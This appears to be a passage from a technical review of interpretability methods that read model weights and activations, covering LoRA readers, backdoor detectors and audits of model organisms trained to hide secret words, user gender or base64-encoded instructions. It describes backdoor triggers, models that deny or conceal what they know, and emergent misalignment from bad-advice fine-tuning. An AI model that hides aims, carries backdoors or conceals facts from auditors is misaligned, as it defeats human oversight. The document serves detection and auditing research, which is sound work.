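Suppose that $a = 3$, $b = 1$, $c = -1$ and $d = 0.1$, and that

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The row sums are 3 and 7, the column sums are 4 and 6, and the total is 10. The top left entry becomes $3 \cdot 1 + 3 - 4 + 1 = 3$, and the full result is

$$Y = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 13 & 14 \end{pmatrix}$$

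If we swap the rows of $X$ and apply the layer again, we get the same numbers with the rows swapped, so the layer is equivariant. The entries of $Y$ sum to 34 in both cases, and that sum is invariant. An unrestricted linear layer on a 100 by 100 matrix would need 100 million coefficients, and nothing would make it treat equivalent orderings alike.

A real network has several matrices, and adjacent ones share an ordering. Each hidden unit corresponds to a row of $W_1$ and a column of $W_2$, so reordering the units moves both. If a reader applied the layer above to each matrix separately, it would lose the pairing between rows and columns. In the two-unit example, it could not distinguish $(2, -1, 3, 5)$ from $(-1, 2, 3, 5)$, even though they define different functions. Weight-space layers therefore add terms that connect the matrices through the shared units. The new value for the incoming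 weight 2, for example, can include a multiple of the outgoing weight 3. The network's own inputs and outputs usually keep a fixed order. For example, the first input may always be the same pixel.

### The main designs

*Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (Navon et al., 2023) derives these layers for simple feedforward networks. It groups the weights into orbits, the sets of positions that a weight can reach through allowed reorderings. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (Zhou et al., 2023) derives an equivalent layer and extends the approach to convolutional networks, which process images. It also proposes a variant with fewer parameters.

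Lim and colleagues and Kofinas and colleagues instead turn the target network into a graph, where each neuron is a node and each weight is an edge between two nodes. A graph network updates every node using the same rule, based on its neighbours and the edges to them, so the order of the nodes makes no difference. The same graph network can also read target networks of different shapes. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) groups these two designs with that of Navon and colleagues.

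It may be simpler to classify a network by its outputs than by its weights. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024) describes backdoor detectors that feed a set of queries to many clean and poisoned models and train a classifier on the outputs. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the outputs, so this approach avoids the symmetry problem. But the queries may not include the trigger, a problem that reading the weights avoids. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) notes that querying language models can also take a lot of compute, and that the results depend on how the prompts are worded.

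### What weights can predict

Simple statistics of a network's weights can be enough to predict its accuracy. Kabra and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Unterthiner and colleagues, who predicted the accuracy of small image classifiers from such statistics with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. ($R^2$ has the same formula as FVE, so 1 is a perfect prediction.) Statistics such as the mean weight in a layer don't depend on the order of the units. According to *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026), Falk and colleagues have since predicted the accuracy of undocumented models on Hugging Face.

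Backdoors in small networks can also be easy to detect. *MLDS* (2021) trained standard classifiers on the weights of 800 clean and 800 backdoored networks for each of five tasks. Most of the classifiers were highly accurate on four of the tasks but clearly less so on the fifth. They had been trained on examples of the same kind of backdoor they were tested on, and an auditor usually won't have such examples.

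The networks in this early work were small. *Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2024) gives typical sizes of 5,000 and 80,000 weights, with some up to 4 million. Langosco and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks that read other networks' weights, which they call meta-models, could automate interpretability. *Meta-Models* (2024) cites their work and uses the name for a design that describes a language model's behaviour in natural language.

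### Reading a LoRA

Putterman and colleagues got to much larger target models by reading only the LoRA, the pair of thin matrices $B$ and $A$ that fine-tuning adds to each weight matrix. The order of the hidden units is mostly not a problem here, because all the fine-tuned models start from the same base model. But the product $BA$ doesn't determine $B$ and $A$. With a single column and row, for example,

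$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 6 \\ 4 & 12 \end{pmatrix}$$

In general, any invertible matrix $G$ gives an equivalent pair, $BG$ and $G^{-1}A$, so every LoRA has infinitely many versions.

Their reader, GL-net, multiplies $B$ on the left by a learned matrix $\Phi$ and $A$ on the right by a learned matrix $\Psi$. It then multiplies the results together, and $G$ cancels:

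$$(\Phi B G)(G^{-1} A \Psi) = \Phi B A \Psi$$

$\Phi$ and $\Psi$ also shrink the product to about 32 by 32, so the reader doesn't have to form the full matrix. Han and colleagues instead use a singular value decomposition (SVD) to convert each LoRA to a standard form before reading it. The SVD splits the weight change into separate directions and gives each one a strength, called its singular value.

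Putterman and colleagues made 2,000 fine-tuned versions of Qwen2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, using different subsets of the same science questions. They trained several readers to predict each version's accuracy on a science test and which of 19 sources its training questions came from.

| Reader | Test accuracy ($R^2$) | Training sources identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network on $B$ and $A$ | 0.107 | 51.6% |
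| Ordinary network on singular values only | 0.983 | 55.1% |
| Ordinary network on the full product $BA$ | 0.981 | 62.5% |
| GL-net | 0.987 | 60.5% |

The ordinary network on $B$ and $A$ shows how much harm the ambiguity does. More surprisingly, the singular values predict accuracy almost perfectly, even though they measure only the strength of the change, not its direction. Reversing the sign of $B$ would leave the singular values unchanged but could stop the fine-tuned model from working. The training settings varied at random between the models, so the reader may be mainly detecting how far training moved the weights.

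In another of their tests, two networks predicted the size of a training set in different ways. The researchers fine-tuned an image generator on pictures from some of ten classes, so the number of classes determined the size of the training set. A network that read only singular values got the number of classes right 73% of the time but was poor at identifying which classes were used. GL-net identified about 90% of the classes correctly but got the number right only 47% of the time, about what one would expect if it was counting the classes it recognized.

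Han and colleagues found a similar gap between predicting performance and identifying content in Llama-3.2-3B. Their predictions of test accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the real scores, but their AUC for identifying which emotions the training text expressed was only 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. That AUC was still higher than those of the other readers they tried, including GL-net.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues (2026) report in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* that their detector perfectly separated clean and poisoned adapters on held-out Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They haven't yet tested it against attackers who know about it and try to evade it. Kabra and colleagues cite separate work by Pitzalis and colleagues, who found that good results on familiar attacks don't carry over to new ones.

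### From a score to a description

A predicted score is much less informative than an explanation. If a reader predicts that a fine-tuned model will get 71% on a science test, the user still doesn't know which questions it will get wrong or why. If a detector flags a backdoor, the user doesn't know what triggers it or what it does. The singular values also show that a predictor can be accurate because of a side effect of training, without any information about what the model learned. Kabra and colleagues consider predicting a single number substantially weaker than giving a structured description of what a network has learned.

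Their weight oracle is meant to close this gap using a language model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion weights. The target models are one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights, not counting the embeddings. A learned linear map turns each row of each weight matrix into a vector of Qwen's input size, and a second learned vector indicates which matrix the row came from.

The researchers first checked whether Qwen could use these weights to simulate the target. When it had to compute the whole MLP step $h + \mathrm{MLP}(h)$ at once, its accuracy stayed at 45%. A classifier given only $h$ reached 45.1%, so Qwen had apparently learned to ignore the weights. This is a shortcut, much like text inversion in activation interpreters. Accuracy reached 99% only after they split the simulation into five calls to Qwen, each for one multiplication by a weight matrix, and used ordinary code for the rest.

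They then trained an oracle to answer 17 fixed questions, such as "Does this model have dead neurons?", on about 4,400 target models. Many of these had deliberate but harmless defects, and none had a backdoor. The oracle's answers detected a standard backdoor in new models with an AUC of 0.93. On a mixture of four kinds of backdoor, including some built to evade detection, the AUC was 0.81.

A hand-built statistic scored 0.93 on the standard backdoor in this mixture, slightly better than the oracle's 0.89. But on two of the other kinds of attack, the statistic scored 0.52 and 0.45, while the oracle scored 0.74 and 0.77. The oracle therefore seems more useful when the kind of attack isn't known in advance.

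It also raises many false alarms. At the setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, it flagged 20% of clean models. If 10 of 1,000 models had such a backdoor, it would catch about 9 and wrongly flag about 198. It answers in words, but only from a short fixed list, such as "large" or "normal" for the size of some weights. These answers can suggest that something is wrong but don't identify the trigger or the behaviour. Kabra and colleagues did not test whether a smaller detector without a language model would do just as well if trained on the same data.

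### Making a model describe its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, get descriptions without converting weights into an input at all. They train one LoRA, the adapter, and add it to a fine-tuned model. The combined model then answers a question about what the fine-tuning taught it. If $W$ is the base model's weights, $\Delta_i$ is the change from fine-tuning number $i$, and $y_i$ is the correct description, training adjusts the adapter $\tau$ to reduce

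$$L(\tau) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{\,W + \Delta_i + \tau}(y_i \mid q)$$

The question $q$ is the same for every model in an experiment, so any information specific to one model has to come from $\Delta_i$. The correct descriptions are easy to obtain because the researchers choose a behaviour first and then fine-tune a model to have it.

The researchers made 4,760 such models, each trained to bring up a different topic, but only when the user's message started with a secret code. Given the right code, one model compared language models to star basketball players. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 of the models and asked the other 100, "What topic have you been trained on?", without giving the code. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

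For Qwen3-4B, the average grade with the adapter was 4.76. Asking the fine-tuned models directly without it scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from their replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did about as well as someone who knew the secret code and could ask 20 questions with it. This is good evidence that weights can reveal a behaviour that ordinary prompts don't trigger.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *learning to interpret weight differences in language models* worries that the triggers are too similar, so the adapter may have found one universal way to set them all off. The paper has some evidence against this, since the same adapter scored 4.66 on models whose trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. But those models also shared a single trigger, so more varied triggers could still be harder.

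Goel and colleagues found two serious limits. The first is that an adapter works only for the kind of fine-tuning it was trained on. They trained a second adapter to recover a headline from a model fine-tuned on 100 news stories about the same event. It scored 4.22 on this task but 1.22 on hidden topics, while the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines. Both low scores are close to what one gets by asking the model. The researchers blame the small and uniform training data.

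The method also can't find the trigger, a three-digit code. Adapters trained to report the code instead of the topic failed on all 100 test cases for each of five models. The researchers suggest that revealing a topic only requires setting off some version of the behaviour, whereas finding the code means running a detection mechanism backwards. They compare this to a program that checks a password against a scrambled copy, where it is easy to see what the program can output but hard to work out the password.

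It is also unclear whether this counts as reading weights, because the adapter changes how the fine-tuned model runs, and Goel and colleagues say it may be learning to interpret activations. Either way, an auditor has to run the fine-tuned model but doesn't need a prompt that triggers the behaviour.

### More fine-tuned models to learn from

Every training example for these adapters is a whole fine-tuned model, so examples are expensive. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that an adapter trained as Goel and colleagues describe can memorize its training models, with the loss falling below 0.01 within 300 steps. They make extra examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models:

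$$\tilde{\theta} = \lambda\,\theta_i + (1 - \lambda)\,\theta_j$$

Models fine-tuned from the same base tend to blend when averaged this way, so the correct description of $\tilde{\theta}$ combines the two original descriptions. Averaging requires no further fine-tuning. On Gemma 3 1B models fine-tuned for language tasks such as translation, it raised the mean grade from 3.95 to 4.24 with the smallest LoRAs and from 4.60 to 4.84 with the largest. The test models were new, but the descriptions of their tasks had all appeared in training, so the adapter only had to recognize familiar tasks.

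In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single adapter on models with many different behaviours. They report that it also works on models fine-tuned in very different ways.

*LoRAcles*, a 2026 ICML paper, again treats the weights as an input and uses self-supervised training examples. The researchers fine-tune a LoRA on a few ordinary documents, then train a language model to answer questions about those documents from the LoRA's weights. In one record from the *LoRAcles* training data, the question is what a model was trained to know or do, and the answer describes practical advice on managing asthma. According to the *LoRAcle* model card on Hugging Face, a version for a 30-billion-weight Qwen model compresses the weight changes into vectors. It inserts these into the residual stream of the base model, much as an activation oracle inserts activations, so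 nobody has to run the fine-tuned model.

Performance improved smoothly with up to 100,000 LoRAs, although the researchers say the method may need refinement to scale further. They also report the first non-trivial success at describing semantic triggers, which depend on the meaning of a prompt instead of a fixed code. However, the interpreters often invent things and currently report only the most noticeable changes, so they are of limited use beyond narrow fine-tuning. The labels may also be incomplete, because they describe the documents, and a model trained on documents about asthma may have changed in ways the documents don't mention.

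The largest target model in this work is Llama-3.3-70B, but the interpreter reads only the LoRA added to it, so it can't report anything the base model already knew or did before fine-tuning. Kabra and colleagues' weight oracle reads a language-model-style network without a base model for comparison, but that network has only about 2,000 weights. They expect feeding in every weight to become computationally impractical beyond a few million weights.

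## Should the interpreter start as a copy of the model it reads?

LIT, the activation oracle and the natural language autoencoder all start as copies of the target model. A different language model can also read the activations if a trained adapter converts them into vectors it can use. Another option is to train a network from scratch, like GL-net, which reads LoRAs and outputs only scores and categories. A network that answered in English would also have to learn the language, and a million examples about activations is very little text for that. In practice, the choice is between a copy of the target and a different language model.

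### The case for a copy

Training doesn't fix which direction in the residual stream stands for which idea. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the target represented sport as $(1, 0)$ and music as $(0, 1)$, while another model happened to do the reverse. A copy of the target can use $(1, 0)$ immediately, because its later layers have learned to treat it as sport. The other model would take it for music unless an adapter first multiplied it by

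$$\Pi = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Real activations have thousands of numbers, and researchers have to learn the right matrix, if there is one, from data.

A copy may also be better placed to understand the target's computations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this the privileged access hypothesis. It holds that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. ("Privileged" has a different meaning in the PersonaQA work.) Li, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned readers on three kinds of question, taking the correct answers from existing interpretability methods.

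One kind of question is what a direction in the target's activations represents. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, and the labels are automatically written descriptions of them.

Another task is to predict the outcome of a patching experiment. For example, the researchers run the target on "Paris is the capital of", replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and record whether the answer changes from France to Italy. The reader makes its prediction from the original sentence, the inserted activations and their location.

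The remaining kind is about how the input influences the target. The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint, such as "The answer is B", and the reader has to predict what the target would answer without the hint.

| Question | Target | Copy | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a direction represents | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Outcome of patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
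| Outcome of patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Answer without the hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Answer without the hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 (Qwen3-8B) |

The scores in the top row are a language model's ratings of how closely the reader's description matches the label, scaled to 100. The other rows give the percentage of outcomes predicted exactly. The copy scored best in every comparison, but only after training. An untrained Qwen predicted 5% of its own patching outcomes and 9% of its answers without the hint.

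### Shared coordinates or shared knowledge?

The results on directions suggest that the copy's advantage comes mostly from shared coordinates. Llama-3-8B, a separate but very similar model, described Llama-3.1-8B's directions as well as the exact copy did (77.0), as did the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions (77.1). The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9 with a randomly initialized adapter. Training the adapter first to match the two models' activations on the same text raised the score to 74.1.

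The adapter mattered even more when the readers described whole activations, which they had not trained on. Scores measured how well a description predicted where in a text the direction would be active, as a correlation scaled to 100. The copy scored 49.7, while the 70B model scored 12.6 with the random adapter and 33.8 with the pretrained one. Qwen, which also started with a random adapter, scored 21.1. Some of Qwen's deficit may therefore come from a poor translation of the activations rather than a lack of privileged access.

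An instruction-tuned version of the target can do better than an exact copy. With Gemma-2-9B as the target, the instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 on directions and the exact copy scored 43.5. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest that the extra abilities from instruction tuning outweighed the slight mismatch in activations. A copy does learn from less data, however. With 0.8% of the training directions, the Llama copy reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen reached 35% of its final score, which was lower.

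On patching, shared knowledge appears to matter more. The researchers also trained copies that received only the sentence and the location, without the inserted activation. When Qwen was the target, its copy still predicted 59.9% of outcomes, more than the 54.1% Llama predicted with the activation. When Llama was the target, the copy without the activation scored 45.2%, again ahead of Qwen with it. Without the activation, the copy therefore keeps more than half of its lead over the other model in one case and about half in the other. A copy shares the target's tendencies, such as how readily it changes its answer, and can use them to predict what the target will do.

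The hint questions don't involve activations. A copy could work out its own answer to the question while ignoring the hint. This is a useful skill, and the results support the privileged access hypothesis as the researchers state it, but they are not evidence that a copy is better at reading activations.

### The case against a copy

An interpreter's mistakes are harder to notice when it shares the target's knowledge, as a copy does. Suppose the target has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If a copy recovers only the phrase "the capital of Australia" from an activation, it will probably answer "Sydney" from its own weights and appear to have read that answer from the activation. A different model would be more likely to guess "Canberra", and the mismatch with the target would show that it was guessing. The usual check is to compare the interpreter's answer with the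 target's behaviour. This check is weakest for a copy, because a copy's guesses tend to agree with that behaviour.

The experiment on censored topics, in which the oracle did no worse without activations, shows that this can happen. An auditor might still find the answer useful because it reveals something the target knows, but it doesn't show that the target was using that knowledge at the chosen token.

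A copy may also have the target's blind spots. If training has taught the target to avoid a subject or deny having a secret, the copy starts with the same habit and might leave the subject out of its descriptions. The evidence for this is thin, and in the censorship experiment, interpreter training seemed to loosen the restrictions. But the target in that experiment had not learned to conceal anything from interpreters, and one that had would be a harder test. Li, Guo and colleagues advise checking a model's descriptions of its own workings against other methods when the stakes are high.

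Cost is another drawback. Each new model family needs its own interpreter, and a copy of a large target is expensive to train.

### Reading one model with another

*Meta-Models* was an early test of an interpreter from a different model family, using Microsoft's Phi-2 to read Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers took one token's activations from every fourth layer and inserted them in place of word vectors in Phi-2's prompt. They trained Phi-2 on yes/no questions about properties such as sentiment, emotion and language, then asked it whether Llama was lying.

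Training on sentiment alone gave about 75% accuracy on this new task, against 50% for guessing. Adding emotion and language questions lowered it to about 50%. These are averages of only two runs, and there was no copy of Llama for comparison. The prompts also set up Llama's behaviour, so recovering the prompt might have been enough to detect a lie. Still, the result shows that an interpreter can get something useful from the activations of a model from another family.

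*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) includes the missing comparison. Its system, UAV, uses an adapter to turn one activation into a series of soft tokens, which are vectors that occupy word positions in the reader's prompt but need not correspond to any word. The adapter first expands the activation into eight vectors of the reader's input size. Learned queries then attend to these eight vectors, and each query produces one soft token. The version that Zhao and colleagues later reused has 64 queries, which is also the maximum number of tokens in a training passage.

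Training has two stages. In the first, the reader stays fixed while the adapter learns to produce soft tokens from which the reader can reconstruct the passage. In the second, the adapter and a LoRA on the reader train together on about 950,000 questions and answers. To interpret a new target model, researchers can keep the LoRA and train only a new adapter.

On Llama-3.1-8B, using a different model as the reader lowered scores only slightly. The researchers scored answers by how similar their meaning was to a reference answer. Llama reading itself scored 0.379, and the smaller Qwen3-4B reading Llama scored 0.369, about the same as a LatentQA interpreter that started as a copy of Llama (0.370). For Gemma-3-4B, scores did not clearly differ between Gemma reading itself and Qwen reading it. The advantage of self-reading was most consistent on questions about specific facts, which are presumably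 more sensitive to small errors in translation.

A larger reader can make up for the mismatch. Qwen3-14B scored 0.388 on Llama's activations, slightly higher than Llama scored on its own, although the researchers did not test the difference for significance. A smaller reader saves computing time. Replacing a 12B copy with a 4B reader cut an epoch (one pass through the training data) from 33.6 to 14.3 GPU-hours across the two stages, with a small increase in loss. Keeping the LoRA and training only a new adapter lowered the score on Llama from 0.369 to 0.346 but made no real difference on Qwen3-4B.

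Zhao and colleagues found a larger gap when they reran UAV on their own questions. A copy of Llama scored 0.492 at reading Llama's activations, compared with 0.439 for Qwen3-4B and 0.374 for Qwen3-0.6B. But in their own system, which answers from a reconstruction of the passage, Qwen3-4B scored higher than Llama after further training (0.624 versus 0.608).

All these questions are about the passage, and UAV's first training stage is text inversion. The results show that a different model can recover a passage from the target's activations about as well as a copy of the target can. They don't show whether it can also read what the target has inferred from the passage or is about to do.

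### Translating the activation for an existing reader

An adapter can also connect a new target to an interpreter that already exists. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, connect each model to a common space through an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$. To give an activation $h_A$ from model A to an interpreter built for model B, they encode it with A's encoder and decode it with B's decoder. Training on matched texts aims for

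$$D_B(E_A(h_A)) \approx h_B$$

where $h_B$ is what B computes on the same text. They built the space from four models. A new model joins by training its own encoder and decoder, and performance levels off with about 10,000 matched text positions. An NLA trained for one model can then describe another's activations without retraining.

This works only for compatible models. Kim and colleagues screened candidate models by fitting a linear map from each one's activations to those of Llama-3.2-3B, then testing how often the map identified the matching text among 4,096 options. Every candidate scored either at least 90% or at most 5%, and they kept only the high scorers. A linear map is apparently not enough to match the other models' activations to Llama's.

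The translation also creates a problem for auditing, because it learns to turn A's activation into what B would have computed. If A has a hidden aim that B lacks, a translation that did this perfectly would remove the aim. Some of it might survive in practice, but this part of the training doesn't reward the adapter for preserving what is specific to A.

### Fine-tuned descendants and suspect models

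One compromise is to train the interpreter on a base model and use it on that model's fine-tuned descendants. The interpreter then shares nearly all of a descendant's coordinates but has not learned what fine-tuning added. Karvonen and colleagues' test with invented people uses this setup, as does the experiment with the hidden words "moon", "ship" and "snow".

An interpreter trained on one model could plausibly work on that model's descendants, because related models have similar activations. Activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average similarity of 85% to those of its base model and roughly zero to Qwen's. But the related readers in Li, Guo and colleagues' experiments were trained on the target's own directions. An interpreter moved to a descendant without further training can't adjust to the remaining differences, which may grow with heavier fine-tuning.

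The alternative is to start from the suspect model. Under the standard NLA recipe, the verbalizer and reconstructor would both be copies of a model whose weights encode the secret. Suppose the suspect model has learned from fine-tuning that Ahmed Hassan likes cricket. The verbalizer could recover his name from an activation and add that he likes cricket from its own weights, even if the activation contained nothing about cricket.

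An NLA that starts from the suspect model could also make the opposite error and omit a secret that the activation does hold. If the activation contains the cricket, a reconstructor that has already learned the fact could rebuild that part from the name alone. The verbalizer would then earn little extra reward for mentioning cricket and might leave it out. A reconstructor based on the original model would need the verbalizer's text to mention it.

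### A comparison that could settle it

The patching experiment lacks one measurement needed to test directly whether the copy reads the activation better. Removing the activation lowered the Qwen copy's score by 4.1 points, but Li, Guo and colleagues don't report how much removing it lowers Llama's score when Llama explains Qwen. If Llama's score fell just as much, the copy's lead would not come from reading the activation better.

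A stronger test would use questions that the text can't answer. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) argues that a monitor that reads a model's internals can outperform a transcript monitor only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle. Researchers could fine-tune several versions of one target model to hold different secrets and give them all the same prompt. They would compare three readers: a copy of the original model, a copy of one of the fine-tuned versions, and an equally capable model from another family with a well-trained adapter. All three would train on the same questions, using activations from the original model only.

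Researchers would ask each reader for a version's secret twice, once with that version's activations and once with activations from a version that has a different secret. The drop in accuracy from the first case to the second measures how much the reader gets from the activations. If the drop is larger for the copy of the original than for the outside model, the copy has better access. If the copy of a fine-tuned version keeps giving its own secret whichever activations it receives, its answers come from its own weights.

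## Does it find secrets and trained-in behaviours it never met in training?

Auditors want an interpreter to find facts or aims that a model has learned but won't reveal. Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles without any examples of this kind, so the task of finding such secrets tests whether an oracle can go beyond its training.

Researchers test this on a model organism, a model they train to have a known secret, because nobody knows what an ordinary model is hiding. They run it on prompts that don't reveal the secret, give the activations to the interpreter, ask what the model is hiding, and compare the answer with what they planted. PersonaQA does this with facts about invented people. The tests in this section use secrets that the model acts on but won't state.

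### Secret words, genders and instructions

Karvonen and colleagues used three sets of secret-keeping models built by Cywiński and colleagues. The first set is for the secret-word test described earlier, which is based on the word game Taboo. It has twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to hint at its own word, such as "gold" or "cloud", without writing it.

Other versions of Gemma learned to answer as if every user had the same gender, and to deny knowing it. The oracle had to choose "Male" or "Female", so guessing would be right half the time. In the third set, a Llama model with 70 billion weights received an extra instruction in base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model had learned to follow this instruction, known as a side constraint, without revealing it. The oracle had to report the instruction.

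Cywiński and colleagues had already tried many other methods on these models, including white-box methods that use the model's internals, such as the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, and black-box methods that use only its text. The best black-box method had the model write the user's message, beginning with words such as "The secret is". This presumably works because the model learned to keep the secret in its own replies, but not in text it writes as the user.

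The oracle named the Taboo word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best white-box method. On side constraints, the oracle scored 59% and the best white-box method 52%. The oracle also beat the white-box methods on gender. It did at least as well as the best black-box method on two of the three tasks and worse on the third.

These results are good for a tool that needs only one question, since the earlier methods used pipelines of up to four steps that people had tuned for each task. But the oracle missed the Taboo word about four times out of five. Its accuracy also depends heavily on which activations it receives. An oracle trained only on system prompt questions scored 4.4% on Taboo with activations from the whole prompt, and 21.6% with one activation from the token that opens the assistant's turn. For this oracle, choosing the right token helped about as much as the full training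 mixture did. On gender, the same oracle scored 91% with the best learning rate tested, but only 65% with the second best. The full mixture made performance much less sensitive to the learning rate.

Text inversion can't explain success on Taboo or gender, because the prompts don't contain the answer. It could explain success on the side constraints, since an oracle could in principle recover the encoded string from the activations and decode it.

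Prompting may be enough for more ordinary problems. In an informal test, Qwen3-8B described the film *Her* and got three of fourteen details wrong. The oracle flagged three details as doubtful, and two of them were wrong. Asking Qwen follow-up questions about its own claims worked about as well. Karvonen and colleagues therefore see the oracle as mainly useful when a model is deliberately hiding something.

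### Models trained on bad advice

The fourth task used six models that had been trained to give risky financial advice, give bad medical advice or encourage dangerous extreme sports. Such training sometimes causes emergent misalignment, in which a model also misbehaves on unrelated topics, for example by recommending self-harm. The oracle's input was the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on a harmless request for a joke.

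An auditing agent based on GPT-5 received ten of the oracle's answers, could question both models, and wrote a hypothesis about the fine-tuning. Another language model graded the hypothesis from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant the agent had roughly identified the topic, such as finance. Higher grades required the agent to notice that something was wrong with the model or its advice. The oracle scored about 2 on average, as did the activation difference lens (ADL), an existing method that applies Patchscopes and steering to the same differences. Agents that could only talk to the models scored slightly lower.

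Karvonen and colleagues consider a score of 2 close to the maximum, because only one of the six models misbehaved much outside its topic, and it did so in 18% of its answers. This seems too generous, because the models still gave bad advice on their own topics, and an agent that identified the topic and hinted at a problem would have earned a 3. Once the oracle had pointed to finance, the agent could have asked the model for financial advice and looked at the answer.

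In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, Karvonen and colleagues again claim that their best oracles match or beat the white-box methods on all four tasks, and match or beat the best method of any kind on three.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran a similar audit on three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained a new activation oracle for this model and also tested an NLA. The agents using the oracle, the NLA or ADL did not prompt the fine-tuned models, while the black-box agent could send them up to five prompts.

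| Fine-tuning topic | ADL | Activation oracle | NLA | Black-box agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three white-box methods beat the black-box agent on every model. ADL had the highest average, even though it requires no training. The oracle came first on financial advice but last of the three white-box methods on medical advice, so its average is weak evidence of how it would do on a new topic. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones of about 2 because the target models differ.

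The NLA lost points partly because its descriptions usually began with the genre and format, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned finance only in passing. The agent mistook these recurring labels for the main finding and missed the relevant information that some of the descriptions contained.

### Are planted secrets unusually easy to read?

These tests may make interpreters look better than they are, because a model fine-tuned for one narrow purpose may carry traces of that purpose even on unrelated text. Karvonen and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow fine-tuning leaves clearly readable traces in activation differences, often strongest at the first few tokens. The Taboo and gender models were trained on 90% ordinary chat data, and the bad-advice models on 50%, to weaken such traces.

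Blasi Núñez and colleagues' results on Taboo models show how strong the trace can be. Using 20 secret words and four base models, they had an NLA describe the difference between each fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. The secret word was most often readable at tokens before the user's message, in the system prompt or the markers around it. Activations there don't depend on what the user asks, so the models apparently represented the secret word, such as "moon" or "ship", before receiving any question.

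This helps an auditor, who doesn't need to find a revealing prompt. But a model that picked up a hidden aim during ordinary training might represent that aim only when it is relevant. Ordinary training also changes thousands of other things, so even a permanent trace would be one of many differences. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their narrow fine-tunes are simpler than realistic training, and they call for tests on more realistic models. Success on a Taboo model shows that an interpreter can report a concept that is strongly present in the activations but absent from the text, which is easier than finding a rare or conditional aim.

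### Using an NLA on a fine-tuned copy

Training a new NLA for every suspect model would be expensive, so it matters whether an NLA trained on the original model still works on fine-tuned versions of it. In Torrielli and colleagues' hidden-word experiment, verbalizers trained on the original models named the secret word at 14 to 27% of token positions in the 12 fine-tuned versions. The control described earlier indicates that they got the word from the activations.

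It is usually impractical for an auditor to describe every token, since each description takes about 130 tokens to write and a transcript can have thousands of positions. Torrielli and colleagues therefore used 4.7 million descriptions to study which positions are worth reading. The data included prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the input to replace the model's real task. Descriptions of tokens inside the hidden instruction mentioned the injection 13 to 66 times as often as descriptions of other tokens.

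They tried to predict which positions were useful from 13 measures of the model's computation, such as how uncertain it was about the next token. In 12 of 14 comparisons, the best of these measures did worse than a predictor that used only a token's place in the conversation, such as whether it belonged to a user message or a template marker. On three of the four datasets, describing 5% of positions kept 95.8% of the success rate achieved by describing all of them.

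However, the predictor learned from descriptions already labelled as relevant or irrelevant to the threat, and each dataset puts the threat in a fixed part of the conversation. An auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding would not have those labels and could not assume that the secret always appears in the same place.

How well an NLA transfers also depends on how much fine-tuning has changed the model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that NLAs reconstructed activations from lightly fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma models about as well as those from the original models, and sometimes better. For the Taboo versions of Llama-3.3-70B, the FVE fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the secret. Ordinary development can also change a model so much that the original NLA becomes unusable, as happened with Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trained on over 5.5 trillion more tokens, mostly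 code.

An NLA trains only on whole activations, which also complicates using it to read a difference between two models. The researchers used word analogies to test whether it can interpret sums and differences. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" should give something close to "queen". The NLAs named the expected word in 80 to 87% of descriptions and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Even for analogies where the activation of the added word (here, "woman") never led to the expected answer on its own, the combined vector led to it in 77 to 82% of descriptions.

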